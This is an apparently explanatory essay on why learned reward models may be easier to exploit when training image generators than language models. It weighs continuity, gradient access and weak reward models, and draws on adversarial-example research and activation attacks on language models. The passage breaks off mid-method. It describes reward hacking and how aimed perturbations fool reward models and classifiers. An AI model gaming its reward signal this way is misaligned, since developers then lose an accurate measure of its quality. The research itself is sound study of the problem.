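# Why learned rewards may be easier to exploit with continuous outputs such as images than with text

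## How image and text generators are trained against a learned reward

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion turns a written prompt into a picture, and a language model such as GPT turns one into text. Developers build both in two stages. During pretraining, a neural network learns to imitate a huge collection of images or documents. During post-training, which is much shorter, developers train the network to produce what people want, such as pictures that look good and match the prompt, or answers that are useful and true. Nobody can write these qualities down as a formula, so developers usually train a second neural network, the reward model, to imitate human judgements. They then adjust the generator until its outputs score highly with the reward model.

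Both image and text generators can raise their reward scores without producing better outputs. This may be easier with images because of differences in what the generators produce and in how much information about the reward their training methods can obtain.

### The reward model and its score

To collect training data, developers show people two outputs for the same prompt and ask which is better. The reward model, r, takes a prompt and one output and returns a single number. Most developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, which Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, set out for images:

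probability that a person prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points to 95%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. As *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) points out, developers fit the model on pairs but use it to score single images. A generator in training may well produce images unlike any in those pairs, and the score for such images is an extrapolation.

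Reward models vary widely in size. The LAION aesthetics predictor, an early and much-used one, is a linear formula on top of CLIP, a network that summarises an image as a list of numbers. It was trained on 176,000 human ratings of images from 1 to 10, according to *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023). *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) started from a 27-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text, and trained it on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of competing models.

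Even a large reward model's score is only a proxy reward, a substitute for the quality actually wanted, which is called the gold reward. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "true reward", a vague mix of beauty, composition, expressive lighting and similar qualities, from the measurable scores that developers optimize in its place. Researchers measure the gold reward by asking people or by using a stronger model in their place. Because human labels are expensive, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters in their study of text. They then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices.

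A learned reward can differ widely from the true quality it is meant to measure. Su and colleagues tested whether popular image reward models, given a picture and two captions, would score the correct caption higher. On questions about where objects stood, PickScore, a widely used reward model, did so 50.6% of the time, when chance would give 50%. On a standard set of human comparisons between images, it agreed with the human choice in 61.6% of cases. HPSv3, a far larger model trained on more than a million pairs, reached 66.8%. Because people disagree about pictures, even a perfect reward model would score below 100% on these comparisons, but this limit doesn't apply to the caption test, where one caption is correct.

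Overoptimization happens when training continues past the point where raising the proxy reward also raises the gold reward. In a recent example, Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an image generator with 32 billion parameters, against their own reward model and, in a separate run, against PickScore. In both runs the reward kept climbing while quality levelled off and then fell. To measure quality, they used Gemini 3.5 Flash to compare the new images with those of the generator from before this training. The best checkpoint won 50.7% of comparisons in the first run and 46.1% in the second. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the figures were 41.7% and 51.7%, so it is uncertain which run did better. Neither run showed much gain by either judge's comparisons. The images' appearance held up better than their content, as the generator increasingly left out things the prompt had asked for.

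Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward through flaws in the reward model rather than through better outputs. *AutoRubric-T2I* lists brightness, contrast and saturation among the superficial features that an image generator can exploit this way.

### Tokens and pixels

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) formalizes this process as a series of choices in which the model reads the tokens so far and picks the next one, until it picks a special token that ends the text. The reward model returns a single number for the whole sequence only after the text ends. There is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog", so the smallest possible edit swaps, adds or deletes a whole token. A reader can see that change, even if it is only a comma.

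An image is an array of numbers. At 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, it has 786,432 of them. During training, all of these values can change at once, each by any small amount, although saving the image to an ordinary file rounds each one to one of 256 levels. Many of these changes are invisible. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) note in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that most bits of a digital image encode details nobody perceives. Some image generators instead produce tokens, chosen from a learned vocabulary of image pieces. These generators help separate explanations based on continuous outputs from those based on other differences between images and text.

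An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a neural network's output changes greatly, even though a person sees no relevant difference. For example, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda can make a classifier label it as a gibbon. A reward model is also a neural network, so its score may be vulnerable to the same kind of change.

### How a diffusion model makes an image

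Most current image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to real images and teach a network to predict the noise from the noisy picture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, often around 50 times, removing a little noise at each step while the prompt steers the result. Flow models are closely related, but their network predicts a direction from noise to image, which they follow in small steps. Doing this on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach and colleagues moved the work into a compressed "latent" space. An encoder learns to shrink an image to a much smaller array, and a decoder learns to restore it. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) gives a 64 by 64 grid as typical for a 512 by 512 image. Denoising happens entirely on the small array, and the decoder then turns the result into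 pixels in a single pass. Training such a generator against a reward therefore affects the pixels only through the decoder, and Rombach and colleagues designed the latent space to leave out imperceptible detail. How much room that leaves for invisible patterns is not obvious in advance.

### Three ways to raise a reward

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest method. The generator draws n outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest proxy reward. The generator's weights don't change. The method depends only on which of the n scores is highest, and it works the same way for text and images.

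Policy gradient methods do change the weights. The generator produces a batch of outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training step makes outputs with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. In its basic form the update follows the average of

r(x) · ∇ log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability that the generator gives to its own output x, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in the generator's weights that raises this probability fastest. The reward enters only as a number that multiplies the gradient. How the reward model arrived at that number makes no difference, and a person or a simple program could supply it just as well. For text, log p(x) is the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens. A diffusion model has no such convenient total, so Black and colleagues treated every denoising step as a separate choice with a known bell-curve probability and summed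 over the steps. One of their rewards was the size of the image file after compression.

The drawback is that the updates are noisy, because a single score for a whole image does not identify which of the many random steps in generating it helped. McAllister and colleagues estimate that close to half of the updates in methods of this type may work against the reward, with progress coming only from their average.

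Reward backpropagation uses more information than a policy gradient. If the reward model is differentiable, meaning that its score changes smoothly with its input, one can compute how the score would respond to a small change in each pixel value, then use the chain rule to work out how to adjust each of the generator's weights to raise the score. The optimizer gets 786,432 derivatives per image, one for each pixel value, instead of a single number. This requires access to the reward model's internals, and every step from the generator's weights to the reward must be differentiable.

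In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), Clark, Vicol and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion by running the reward's gradient back through the decoder and the denoising steps. Going back through all 50 steps sometimes made the gradients explode, and going back through only the last step improved the reward most for a given amount of computing time. Their method raised the LAION aesthetics score more than 200 times faster than the policy gradient method of Black and colleagues. After some initial improvement, however, the generator began producing nearly the same high-scoring image over and over. Clark and colleagues also list making adversarial examples as one use of their method.

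Backpropagation's speed advantage may not be general. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) trained on 1.5 million prompts with a different reward model. Their policy gradient method converged in about 1,000 steps, compared with about 4,000 for backpropagation, but took 12.1 hours, compared with 8.4.

### Why sampling blocks the gradient for text

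In a diffusion model, the randomness comes from noise, which is an array of numbers. With the noise fixed, a small change to the generator's weights slightly changes the finished image and its score. Backpropagation can compute how the score depends on the weights by working back through the image and the steps that generated it.

In a language model, the chain of derivatives from the score back to the weights breaks at every token, because the network computes a probability for each item in the vocabulary and then draws one. If the weights change slightly while the random draw is held fixed, the same token almost always comes out and the score does not change. Occasionally a different token comes out and the score jumps. Neither case yields a usable gradient. Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) write in *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* that "sampling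 breaks differentiability". They study language models that fill in tokens by a diffusion-like process, so the obstacle comes from the output being made of tokens, and a diffusion procedure alone does not remove it.

One way to backpropagate from a reward model into text is to feed the reward model a weighted blend of tokens instead of the sampled token. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of this to get gradients from a model that judges safety. Tejaswi and colleagues explain that reward models train only on real tokens and become unreliable on blends. Another way is to score the real token but compute the gradient as if the input had been the blend, which keeps the score reliable but makes the gradient inaccurate. Both errors grow when the language model spreads its probability across several possible next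 tokens. Backpropagation into text is therefore only approximate, and policy gradients and best-of-n remain the usual methods.

### Measuring how far training has moved the generator

All three methods move the generator away from the reference model, which is the generator as it was before reward training. The standard measure of this distance is the KL divergence, the average of log(p(x) / p_ref(x)) over outputs x of the trained generator, where p(x) and p_ref(x) are the probabilities of x under the trained generator and the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the trained generator produces only the better half of the reference model's outputs, each twice as often as before, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

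For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence with an exact formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, so keeping the best of 1,000 samples gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats. They plot their overoptimization curves against the square root of the KL divergence, which they call the distance d and which is about 2.4 in this example. During training, developers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the generator near its starting point.

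### The question and three possible answers

Learned rewards may be easier to exploit with images than with text. One possible explanation is that image outputs are continuous, so many pixel changes, each too small to notice, can add up to a large change in the score. Text has no equivalent of such small changes. On this view, reward hacking in images is related to adversarial examples.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize instead that backpropagation methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have direct access to the reward model's gradients. That access is usually available when training image generators but not language models, so the apparent difference between images and text might come from the training methods.

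The remaining explanation is that image reward models are worse than text reward models. Any optimizer, with or without gradients, can find many ways to exploit a reward model that cannot tell left from right, and a language model trained against an equally poor reward model might do no better.

The three causes usually occur together, which makes them hard to separate, but they lead to different predictions. If continuity is enough, policy gradient training on images should also find changes that raise the score but mean nothing to a viewer. If gradient access is the cause, training without the reward model's gradient should remove most of the difference between images and text. If weak reward models are the cause, a better reward model should reduce the problem whichever training method developers use.

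## The view that continuous outputs are the cause

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) describes reward hacking in diffusion models as a form of adversarial attack. This description can be right only if changes that people would not notice can greatly alter a reward model's score, so the case for the continuity view starts with why neural networks are this sensitive.

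### Many small pushes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like a weighted sum of their inputs. When researchers first found such examples, many had suspected that networks were too irregular, with outputs that change abruptly between similar inputs.

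Their argument was about classifiers, but it carries over directly to a reward model r that reads an image x made of n numbers. For small changes, the reward responds roughly like this:

r(x + δ) ≈ r(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here δᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value, and gᵢ, the i-th entry of the gradient, is how fast the reward rises with that value. Suppose each value may move by at most e, where e is too small to see. The best strategy is to move every value by the full e, up where gᵢ is positive and down where it is negative. Every term then helps, and the reward rises by

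e × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

A random change of the same size moves each value up or down by e on the toss of a coin. About half of the terms raise the reward and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is only

e × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²)

which is e times the gradient's Euclidean length.

The largest change to any single pixel value stays at e no matter how many values the image has, but the total effect grows as more terms join the sum. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in pictures. The network responds to whichever signal lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the image are far stronger. A classifier should ignore changes too small to store in the 8 bits that most image files use for each value. The change that switched the network's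 label from panda to gibbon was about the size of the smallest step those 8 bits can record.

They also tested a model for which the formula is exact, a simple linear classifier that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the original digits, and 99% after an aimed change of 0.25 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits. As the argument suggests, training on digits with random noise gave little protection against aimed changes. Networks trained this way still misclassified 86% to 90% of the aimed examples, compared with 89% for a network without such training.

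### The numbers for a typical reward model

CLIP and many models built on it first resize an image to 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 150,528 values. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, their average absolute size is about 0.80s. The aimed change is then worth

e × 150,528 × 0.80s ≈ 120,000 × e × s

and the random change typically moves the reward by

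e × √150,528 × s ≈ 388 × e × s

The aimed change is therefore worth about 310 standard deviations of the random one.

Suppose a faint random change to an image typically moves its reward score by 0.01 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.01 points shifts the predicted chance of winning a comparison from 50% to 50.25%. An equally faint change chosen to raise the score would add 3.1 points. The reward model would then predict that people prefer the altered image to the original 96% of the time, even though they could not tell the two apart. Trying many random changes would not come close to this, because the best of 1,000 would raise the score by only about 3.2 standard deviations.

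The bell curve is an assumption, and the advantage is smaller when the gradient is uneven. If only a tenth of the pixel values affected the reward, the figure would be about 98 instead of 310.

Image size matters too, though less than Goodfellow and colleagues thought. They expected the effect of an aimed change to grow in proportion to n. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) pointed out that developers give a neuron smaller starting weights when it has more inputs, typically in proportion to 1/√n. The effect then grows with √n, so doubling an image's width and height doubles the vulnerability. They proved this for a wide class of untrained networks and tested it on trained ones using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures. They enlarged the pictures to as much as 256 by 256 by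 copying pixels and trained a separate network for each size. The sum of the absolute gradient entries grew with √n, as predicted. Copied pixels add no information, so the content of the pictures cannot explain the growth.

The same experiments suggest that a large input is not enough to make a network vulnerable. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained their networks on adversarial examples, vulnerability grew less with image size and eventually stopped growing with it, at first with almost no loss of accuracy. They also found much larger gradients on test images than on training images. That is a bad sign for reward models, which have to score whatever a generator produces during training, including images unlike those they learned from.

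Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* They attacked a classifier that reads the same 150,528 values, but let the attack change only a random subset of them. When each value could change by at most e, the success rate depended almost entirely on e times the share of values the attack could change, as it would in a purely linear model. An attack limited to a tenth of the values had to change each one ten times as much to succeed as often.

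### Where the approximation fails

No useful reward model is linear over long distances. Pixel values cannot go below black or above white, and the slopes gᵢ change as the image changes. Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space, with a different formula in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linear assumption by tracing the straight path from an image to its adversarial version. The path crossed many of these regions, and it tended to cross more of them than a path in a random direction did. The strict assumption that one linear formula covers the whole neighbourhood of an image is therefore false.

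The argument can still hold despite this, because it only requires most slopes to keep their sign along the way. When Goodfellow and colleagues plotted a network's outputs along an adversarial direction, the lines consisted of a few nearly straight pieces, and the network gave the same wrong answer over a wide range. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that for changes of 0.5% of the pixel range, the average gradient size predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of how it was trained. Both experiments used small classifiers, so the figure of 310 is a rough guide to the effect of very small changes to a reward model's input. For larger changes, an optimizer recomputes the gradient after every step, and the total gain may be well above or below the estimate from the first gradient.

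### From one altered image to a trained generator

An attacker alters one finished image, whereas reward training changes the weights of a generator that must then produce high-scoring patterns for many prompts. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact starting point, so the same perturbation can work on many different images. A generator might therefore need to learn only a few patterns that raise the score on almost any image, rather than a separate delicate pattern for each one, which would be harder to learn.

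The generator also limits which changes are possible. Stable Diffusion's 64 by 64 latent grid has four numbers at each position, or 16,384 in all. The effect of this limit is easier to estimate if we cap the total size of the change instead of the change to each value. A change aimed at raising the reward then raises it by √n times the standard deviation of the effect of random changes of the same size, where n is the number of values that can vary freely. This multiple is 388 if every value the reward model reads can vary freely. It would be 128, still very large, if the decoder gave access to 16,384 random directions in that space. But the decoder's directions are far from random, and changes along many of them may be plainly visible because the latent space leaves out most imperceptible detail.

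Some evidence suggests that denoising also filters out fine changes. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) keeps the generator's weights fixed and searches for starting noise that leads to a high reward. With 200 reward evaluations per search on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, searching over the coarse patterns in the noise raised an aesthetics score from about 5.2 to 6.49, while searching over the fine patterns raised it to only 5.84. Fine changes to the starting noise have little effect on the finished image, so a generator with fixed weights offers some protection against exploits that rely on fine detail. Reward training can remove this protection because it can change the weights that govern the last denoising steps, where fine detail appears.

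### Why text has no equivalent

In text, e cannot be small, because the smallest possible edit changes a whole token. A text of 500 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 25 million possible single-token replacements. Each one is visible, and no exact derivative gives its effect on the reward.

Readers can notice an edit without objecting to it, though. They would accept "large" for "big" in most sentences, and a reward model might slightly prefer one of the two. Suppose that each of the 500 positions offered a choice between two equally good words, and that the effects of these choices on the score simply added up. By the same formula as before, the best combination would score about 18 standard deviations above the average random combination. That is far below the 310 for images, but far above the 3.2 from keeping the best of 1,000 random combinations. Real sentences allow less freedom,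 since the right word at one position depends on its neighbours. Even so, the calculation suggests that text differs from images in degree, and that small acceptable edits could add up in text too.

### The dimension hypothesis

Another explanation, related to the linear argument, is that an image consists of many thousands of numbers and a classifier's answer of only a few, so the images that a network classifies as cats may be spread through nearly the whole space of possible images. Any picture of a dog would then be very close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

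Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure this for CLIP, the network beneath the LAION aesthetics predictor. They started from random noise and adjusted it along the gradient until CLIP matched it to a phrase such as "a photo of a bedroom" with a similarity of at least 0.6. Real photographs typically reach about 0.3 for short phrases. After collecting many such images, they calculated the effective number of dimensions the collection spreads over:

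(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

Each λ is the variance of the collection along one of its principal directions. The result is 1 if the images differ along a single line and n if they differ equally in all n directions. CLIP's collections scored over 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, while real photographs scored about 20. Replacing the phrase with random letters gave much the same result.

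The method may account for part of this huge number. The search starts from random noise, which already varies in every direction, and if a slight change is enough for CLIP to classify an image as a bedroom, the final images keep most of that variation. The result still means that CLIP will classify some image close to almost any patch of noise as a bedroom. Salvatore and colleagues also report that, across 18 classifiers, those with lower-dimensional collections resisted attacks better, which is harder to attribute to the starting noise.

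Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Unaligning Everything*, worked mainly with ImageBind, a model built on CLIP that summarises images and texts as lists of 1,024 numbers, so that a picture and its description get similar lists. They followed the gradient to change the pixels of a real photograph until its list matched that of an unrelated text. They succeeded with every text and photograph they tried, and the changes were unnoticeable. Anyone who can control the whole list can presumably control a weighted sum of its numbers, such as the LAION score.

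### Hidden patterns that really predict something

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, doubt that the dimension of the input is enough to explain adversarial examples. In their terms, a feature is any function that turns an image into a number. It is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small, well-aimed change to the image can destroy or reverse the correlation. They claim that ordinary photographs contain many patterns that people can't see but that help predict what the photograph shows. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using these patterns.

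The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used pictures from CIFAR-10. Each picture was altered imperceptibly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then relabelled with that class. To a person, the new collection looks like dogs marked "cat" and ships marked "frog". The researchers trained a fresh network on this collection and tested it on normal, correctly labelled pictures. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. In a harder version, all the pictures in a given class got the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible content would answer wrongly. The network still got 43.7% right. The imperceptible changes must have contained real information about the classes.

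For reward models, this would mean that some exploitable patterns really do correlate with quality in the training data. If well-liked photographs tended to come from better cameras, a reward model could learn to treat those cameras' faint noise pattern as a sign of quality, and a generator could then add the pattern to any image. Ilyas and colleagues also filtered a set of pictures to keep mainly the robust features. Ordinary training on the filtered pictures produced a considerably more robust network, even though they had as many pixels as before. A large continuous input leaves room for such faint patterns, but whether they raise the reward depends on what the reward model has learned.

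Other researchers dispute how far this explanation holds. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as natural ones, since a network should then be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points to adversarial examples that do not rely on such features and come instead from blind spots in one particular set of weights. The distinction matters when researchers use a second reward model to check for reward hacking, because the two models would disagree over a blind spot peculiar to the first but would both be fooled by a non-robust feature they had both learned.

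### A test with language models

Image classifiers are poorly suited to testing the dimension hypothesis because their outputs are always much smaller than their inputs. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) instead used language models, where an experimenter can set the size of both. The attacker tried to make the model continue a text with an exact sequence of t randomly chosen tokens.

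A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its activations. In most of the experiments Fort changed the activations of the first a tokens directly, which made the input continuous, like an image. An optimizer adjusted these numbers for up to 300 steps using the gradient, and the attack counted as a success if every target token became the model's top prediction. Fort then recorded t_max, the target length at which half of the attacks succeeded. It followed a simple law:

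t_max = κ × a

Here κ is a constant for each model. It is about 128 for Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, so an attacker who controls the activations of a single token can dictate about 128 tokens of output. The law also held when Fort let the attacker change only a fraction of each token's activation values, or required one change to work on several texts at once. Using a quarter of the values cut the controllable output to about a quarter.

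To compare models, Fort counted bits. A token with d activations of 16 bits each offers the attacker 16d bits. An output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits to specify, or about 15.6 for these models. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit is therefore

16d / (κ × log₂V)

Fort's abstract gives this number as roughly 16 to 25 and calls it remarkably constant. The measurements for individual models vary more than that:

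| Model | Activations per token (d) | Output tokens controlled per attacked token (κ) | Input bits per output bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

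The range of 16 to 25 roughly fits the Pythia family, but the numbers run from 15 to 49 across all eight models. Three of the models have 2,048 activations per token, yet the attacker's control over them differs by a factor of three. Dimension explains a good deal of the variation, but how each model was trained evidently matters too.

Fort also ran the attack with real tokens on the smallest Pythia model, trying every token in the vocabulary at one position after another and keeping the best. This took about 8 input tokens for each output token, compared with about 1/24 of a token's activations, so the continuous attack was about 200 times as strong per token. But a token's activations in this model hold 8,192 bits, 525 times as many as the 15.6 bits in the token itself. For each bit of output, the token attack needed 8.3 bits of input and the activation attack needed 21.7, or 2.6 times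 as many. Fort writes in the introduction that the two are within a factor of 2 of each other.

That fits poorly with the view that continuity itself is the cause. Discrete tokens gave the attacker at least as much control per bit, and the continuous input gave more control in total because it had so many more bits. The per-bit gap may be partly an artefact, as Fort suspects that the models don't use all 16 bits of each activation. If they used only about 6, the two attacks would be equally efficient per bit. But the token search was crude and never revisited a choice, and a better search would make tokens look even more efficient.

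Fort measured how much an attacker can control by changing the activations, without limiting the size of the changes. The experiments do not show how much of this control would remain if the changes had to be too small to notice.

### The objection that a reward is only one number

If reward models are vulnerable because their input is much larger than their output, they should be vulnerable with text too. A 500-token text holds about 7,800 bits, while the reward is a single number of perhaps 16 bits. The input image for a typical reward model has 150,528 8-bit values, or about 1.2 million bits. That is about 150 times as much as the text, but both inputs are far larger than the reward.

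Fort's rates give a rough idea of how little of the output an attacker would need to change to control a reward, although nobody measured them on reward models. At 8.3 input bits per output bit, controlling a 16-bit reward would take 133 bits, or 8 or 9 tokens out of 500. At 25 input bits per output bit, the rate for the least efficient Pythia attack, it would take 400 bits, or 50 pixel values out of 150,528. An attacker limited to changes that a person would accept could still have enough bits. A 500-token text with two equally good choices at each position has 500 free bits, and an image in which only the last bit of each pixel value may change has 150,528.

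The dimension hypothesis implies that there are many good-looking texts with undeserved scores, so it cannot by itself explain why images would be easier to exploit. A defender of the continuity view has to argue that such flaws are easier to find and hide in images.

The argument that flaws are easier to find with continuous outputs is strong when the optimizer has the reward's gradient. One backward pass gives the direction in which to change all 150,528 values of an image. Fort's token search had to try about 50,000 tokens at each position. To force a single output token half of the time, it had to change about 12 positions, which took some 600,000 trials, while the activation attack needed at most 300 gradient steps. More efficient text searches exist, and the size of the gap depends on how good they are.

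An invisible change that raises the proxy reward leaves the gold reward where it was, because people see the same picture as before. Yet the failures that researchers report are often visible, such as the nearly identical images that Clark and colleagues got or the missing objects in Ban and colleagues' pictures. Defenders of the view can answer that reward training doesn't limit the size of the change. A change that raises the proxy reward when it is faint may keep raising it as it grows, and nothing makes the optimizer stop when people begin to notice. That would account for odd textures and excessive contrast. It is a less convincing explanation when a generator leaves out half of what the prompt asked for, which looks more like the result of a reward model that fails to check the content.

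The advantage in finding flaws also depends on what information the optimizer gets about the reward. If it gets only scores, random changes to the pixels raise the reward by a few standard deviations at best, far less than the 310 in the linear argument. Much of the advantage in that argument may therefore come from training methods that can use the reward model's gradient, rather than from pixels themselves.

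## The view that access to the reward's gradient is the cause

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the damage depends on how much information about the reward the optimizer gets from each output, rather than on whether the output is an image. On this view, images look worse than text only because developers usually differentiate image rewards.

The extra information from the gradient can speed up training. *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports that methods using the reward's gradient noticeably changed the images of FLUX, an image generator, within 30 steps. GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares the scores of several outputs for the same prompt, needed more than 100. But a faster optimizer might only reach the same flaws in the reward sooner, and developers could stop it sooner. For the gradient view to be right, gradients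 must lead to flaws that methods using only scores would miss. Testing this means comparing methods at the same reward, or at the same KL divergence from the reference model, rather than after the same number of steps.

The two views make different predictions once output and information are separated:

| | Optimizer gets the reward's gradient | Optimizer gets scores only |
|---|---|---|
| **Continuous output** | Reward backpropagation into an image generator. Both views predict heavy exploitation. | Policy gradient training of an image generator. The continuity view predicts heavy exploitation, the gradient view light. |
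| **Discrete output** | Reward backpropagation into tokens through a smooth approximation. The gradient view predicts heavy exploitation, the continuity view light. | Best-of-n or policy gradient training of a language model. Both views predict light exploitation. |

Most comparisons of images with text are between the top left and bottom right cells, where the views make the same predictions. Only results from the other two cells can distinguish the views.

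### What an optimizer can find with scores alone

Suppose an optimizer makes n random changes to an image, all of the same small size, and keeps the one with the highest reward. For small changes the effects on the reward follow a bell curve. The chance that one of them exceeds t standard deviations is less than e^(−t²/2), so the expected number above t is less than

n × e^(−t²/2)

This bound falls to 1 at t = √(2 ln n), and the best of the n changes will rarely exceed that value by much. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 3.7, slightly above the true average for the best change, 3.2. For a million changes it gives only 5.3. An optimizer relying on luck would need more than 10²⁰⁰ tries to get even a tenth of the 388 standard deviations available along the gradient.

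Experiments and theory on classifiers agree with this view. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs withstood random noise at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves the same square-root rule for linear classifiers and extends it to attackers who can choose the best direction only within a random subspace. If the subspace has m of the d input dimensions, the attacker needs a change about √(d/m) times as large as one who can use them all. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large.

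That extension weakens the gradient view, because an optimizer that combines its scores does far better than one that keeps only the best direction, and it can do so without differentiating the reward model. Suppose the optimizer tests k random directions, multiplies each by the change in reward it caused, and adds up the results. Random directions in so large a space are nearly perpendicular, so the sum points along the part of the gradient that lies within the k directions tested. A step along it gains about √k standard deviations. With 1,000 tests, the gain is about 32 standard deviations, ten times the gain from keeping the best of 1,000.

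Policy gradient training also combines scores in this way, over far more than 1,000 images, but it has two limitations. First, its images come from many prompts, so the evidence adds up only if the same pattern raises the score on most of them, as Goodfellow and colleagues' argument suggests it might. Second, it tests the variations that the generator's own sampling produces, such as a different background or a moved object, rather than random pixel changes. A faint pattern that never appears in the samples gets no score and no reinforcement. Backpropagation can push the weights towards any pattern they are able to produce, including one that never appears in the samples. This difference is probably the best reason to expect gradient access to matter.

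### The original evidence from image training

Zhang and colleagues based their hypothesis on training Stable Diffusion 2 with several methods against ImageReward, a reward model built from 137,000 expert comparisons. DRaFT, from Clark and colleagues, and ReFL both backpropagate the reward's gradient, with ReFL sending it back from one randomly chosen denoising step. Three other methods used only the reward's scores: Zhang and colleagues' own policy gradient method, a reward-weighted method that trains on the original generator's images and gives high-scoring ones more weight, and RAFT, which trains repeatedly on the current generator's best-scoring images. People then compared images for 400 prompts, with five raters for each comparison.

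| Method | What the optimizer gets | ImageReward (the proxy) | LAION aesthetics | Rank by human preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| ReFL | Gradient | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| DRaFT | Gradient | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| Policy gradient | Scores | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted | Scores | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| RAFT | Scores | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

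ReFL reached by far the highest proxy reward but came fourth with human raters. Its images, like some of DRaFT's, were over-detailed and full of high-frequency noise, meaning fine grain that changes from one pixel to the next. The comparison between DRaFT and the policy gradient method is stronger evidence because they ended with nearly the same proxy reward, yet people preferred the policy gradient images, as one would expect if using the reward's gradient produces worse images for the same score.

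However, the ranking doesn't entirely follow gradient access. RAFT used only scores and came last, after its training diverged. The two methods with matching rewards also differed in whether they kept training the generator on ordinary captioned images during reward training, which keeps its output close to realistic pictures. Zhang and colleagues' method did this and DRaFT didn't. When they removed this training from their method, its images also became grainy and less realistic, so grain evidently doesn't require access to the reward's gradient. Gradients may well make the problem worse, though, because ReFL included the training on captioned images and still produced noise.

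### Comparing pairs of nearby images

McAllister and colleagues offer a more exact account of why raw gradients might mislead, along with a training method that avoids them. Their method, finite difference flow optimization, estimates the direction of improvement by comparing two similar images:

1. The generator makes two images for the same prompt from the same starting noise, with a little fresh randomness at each step. The images usually share a layout and differ in details.
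2. The reward model scores both. Let Δx be the second image minus the first, and ΔR the difference between their rewards.
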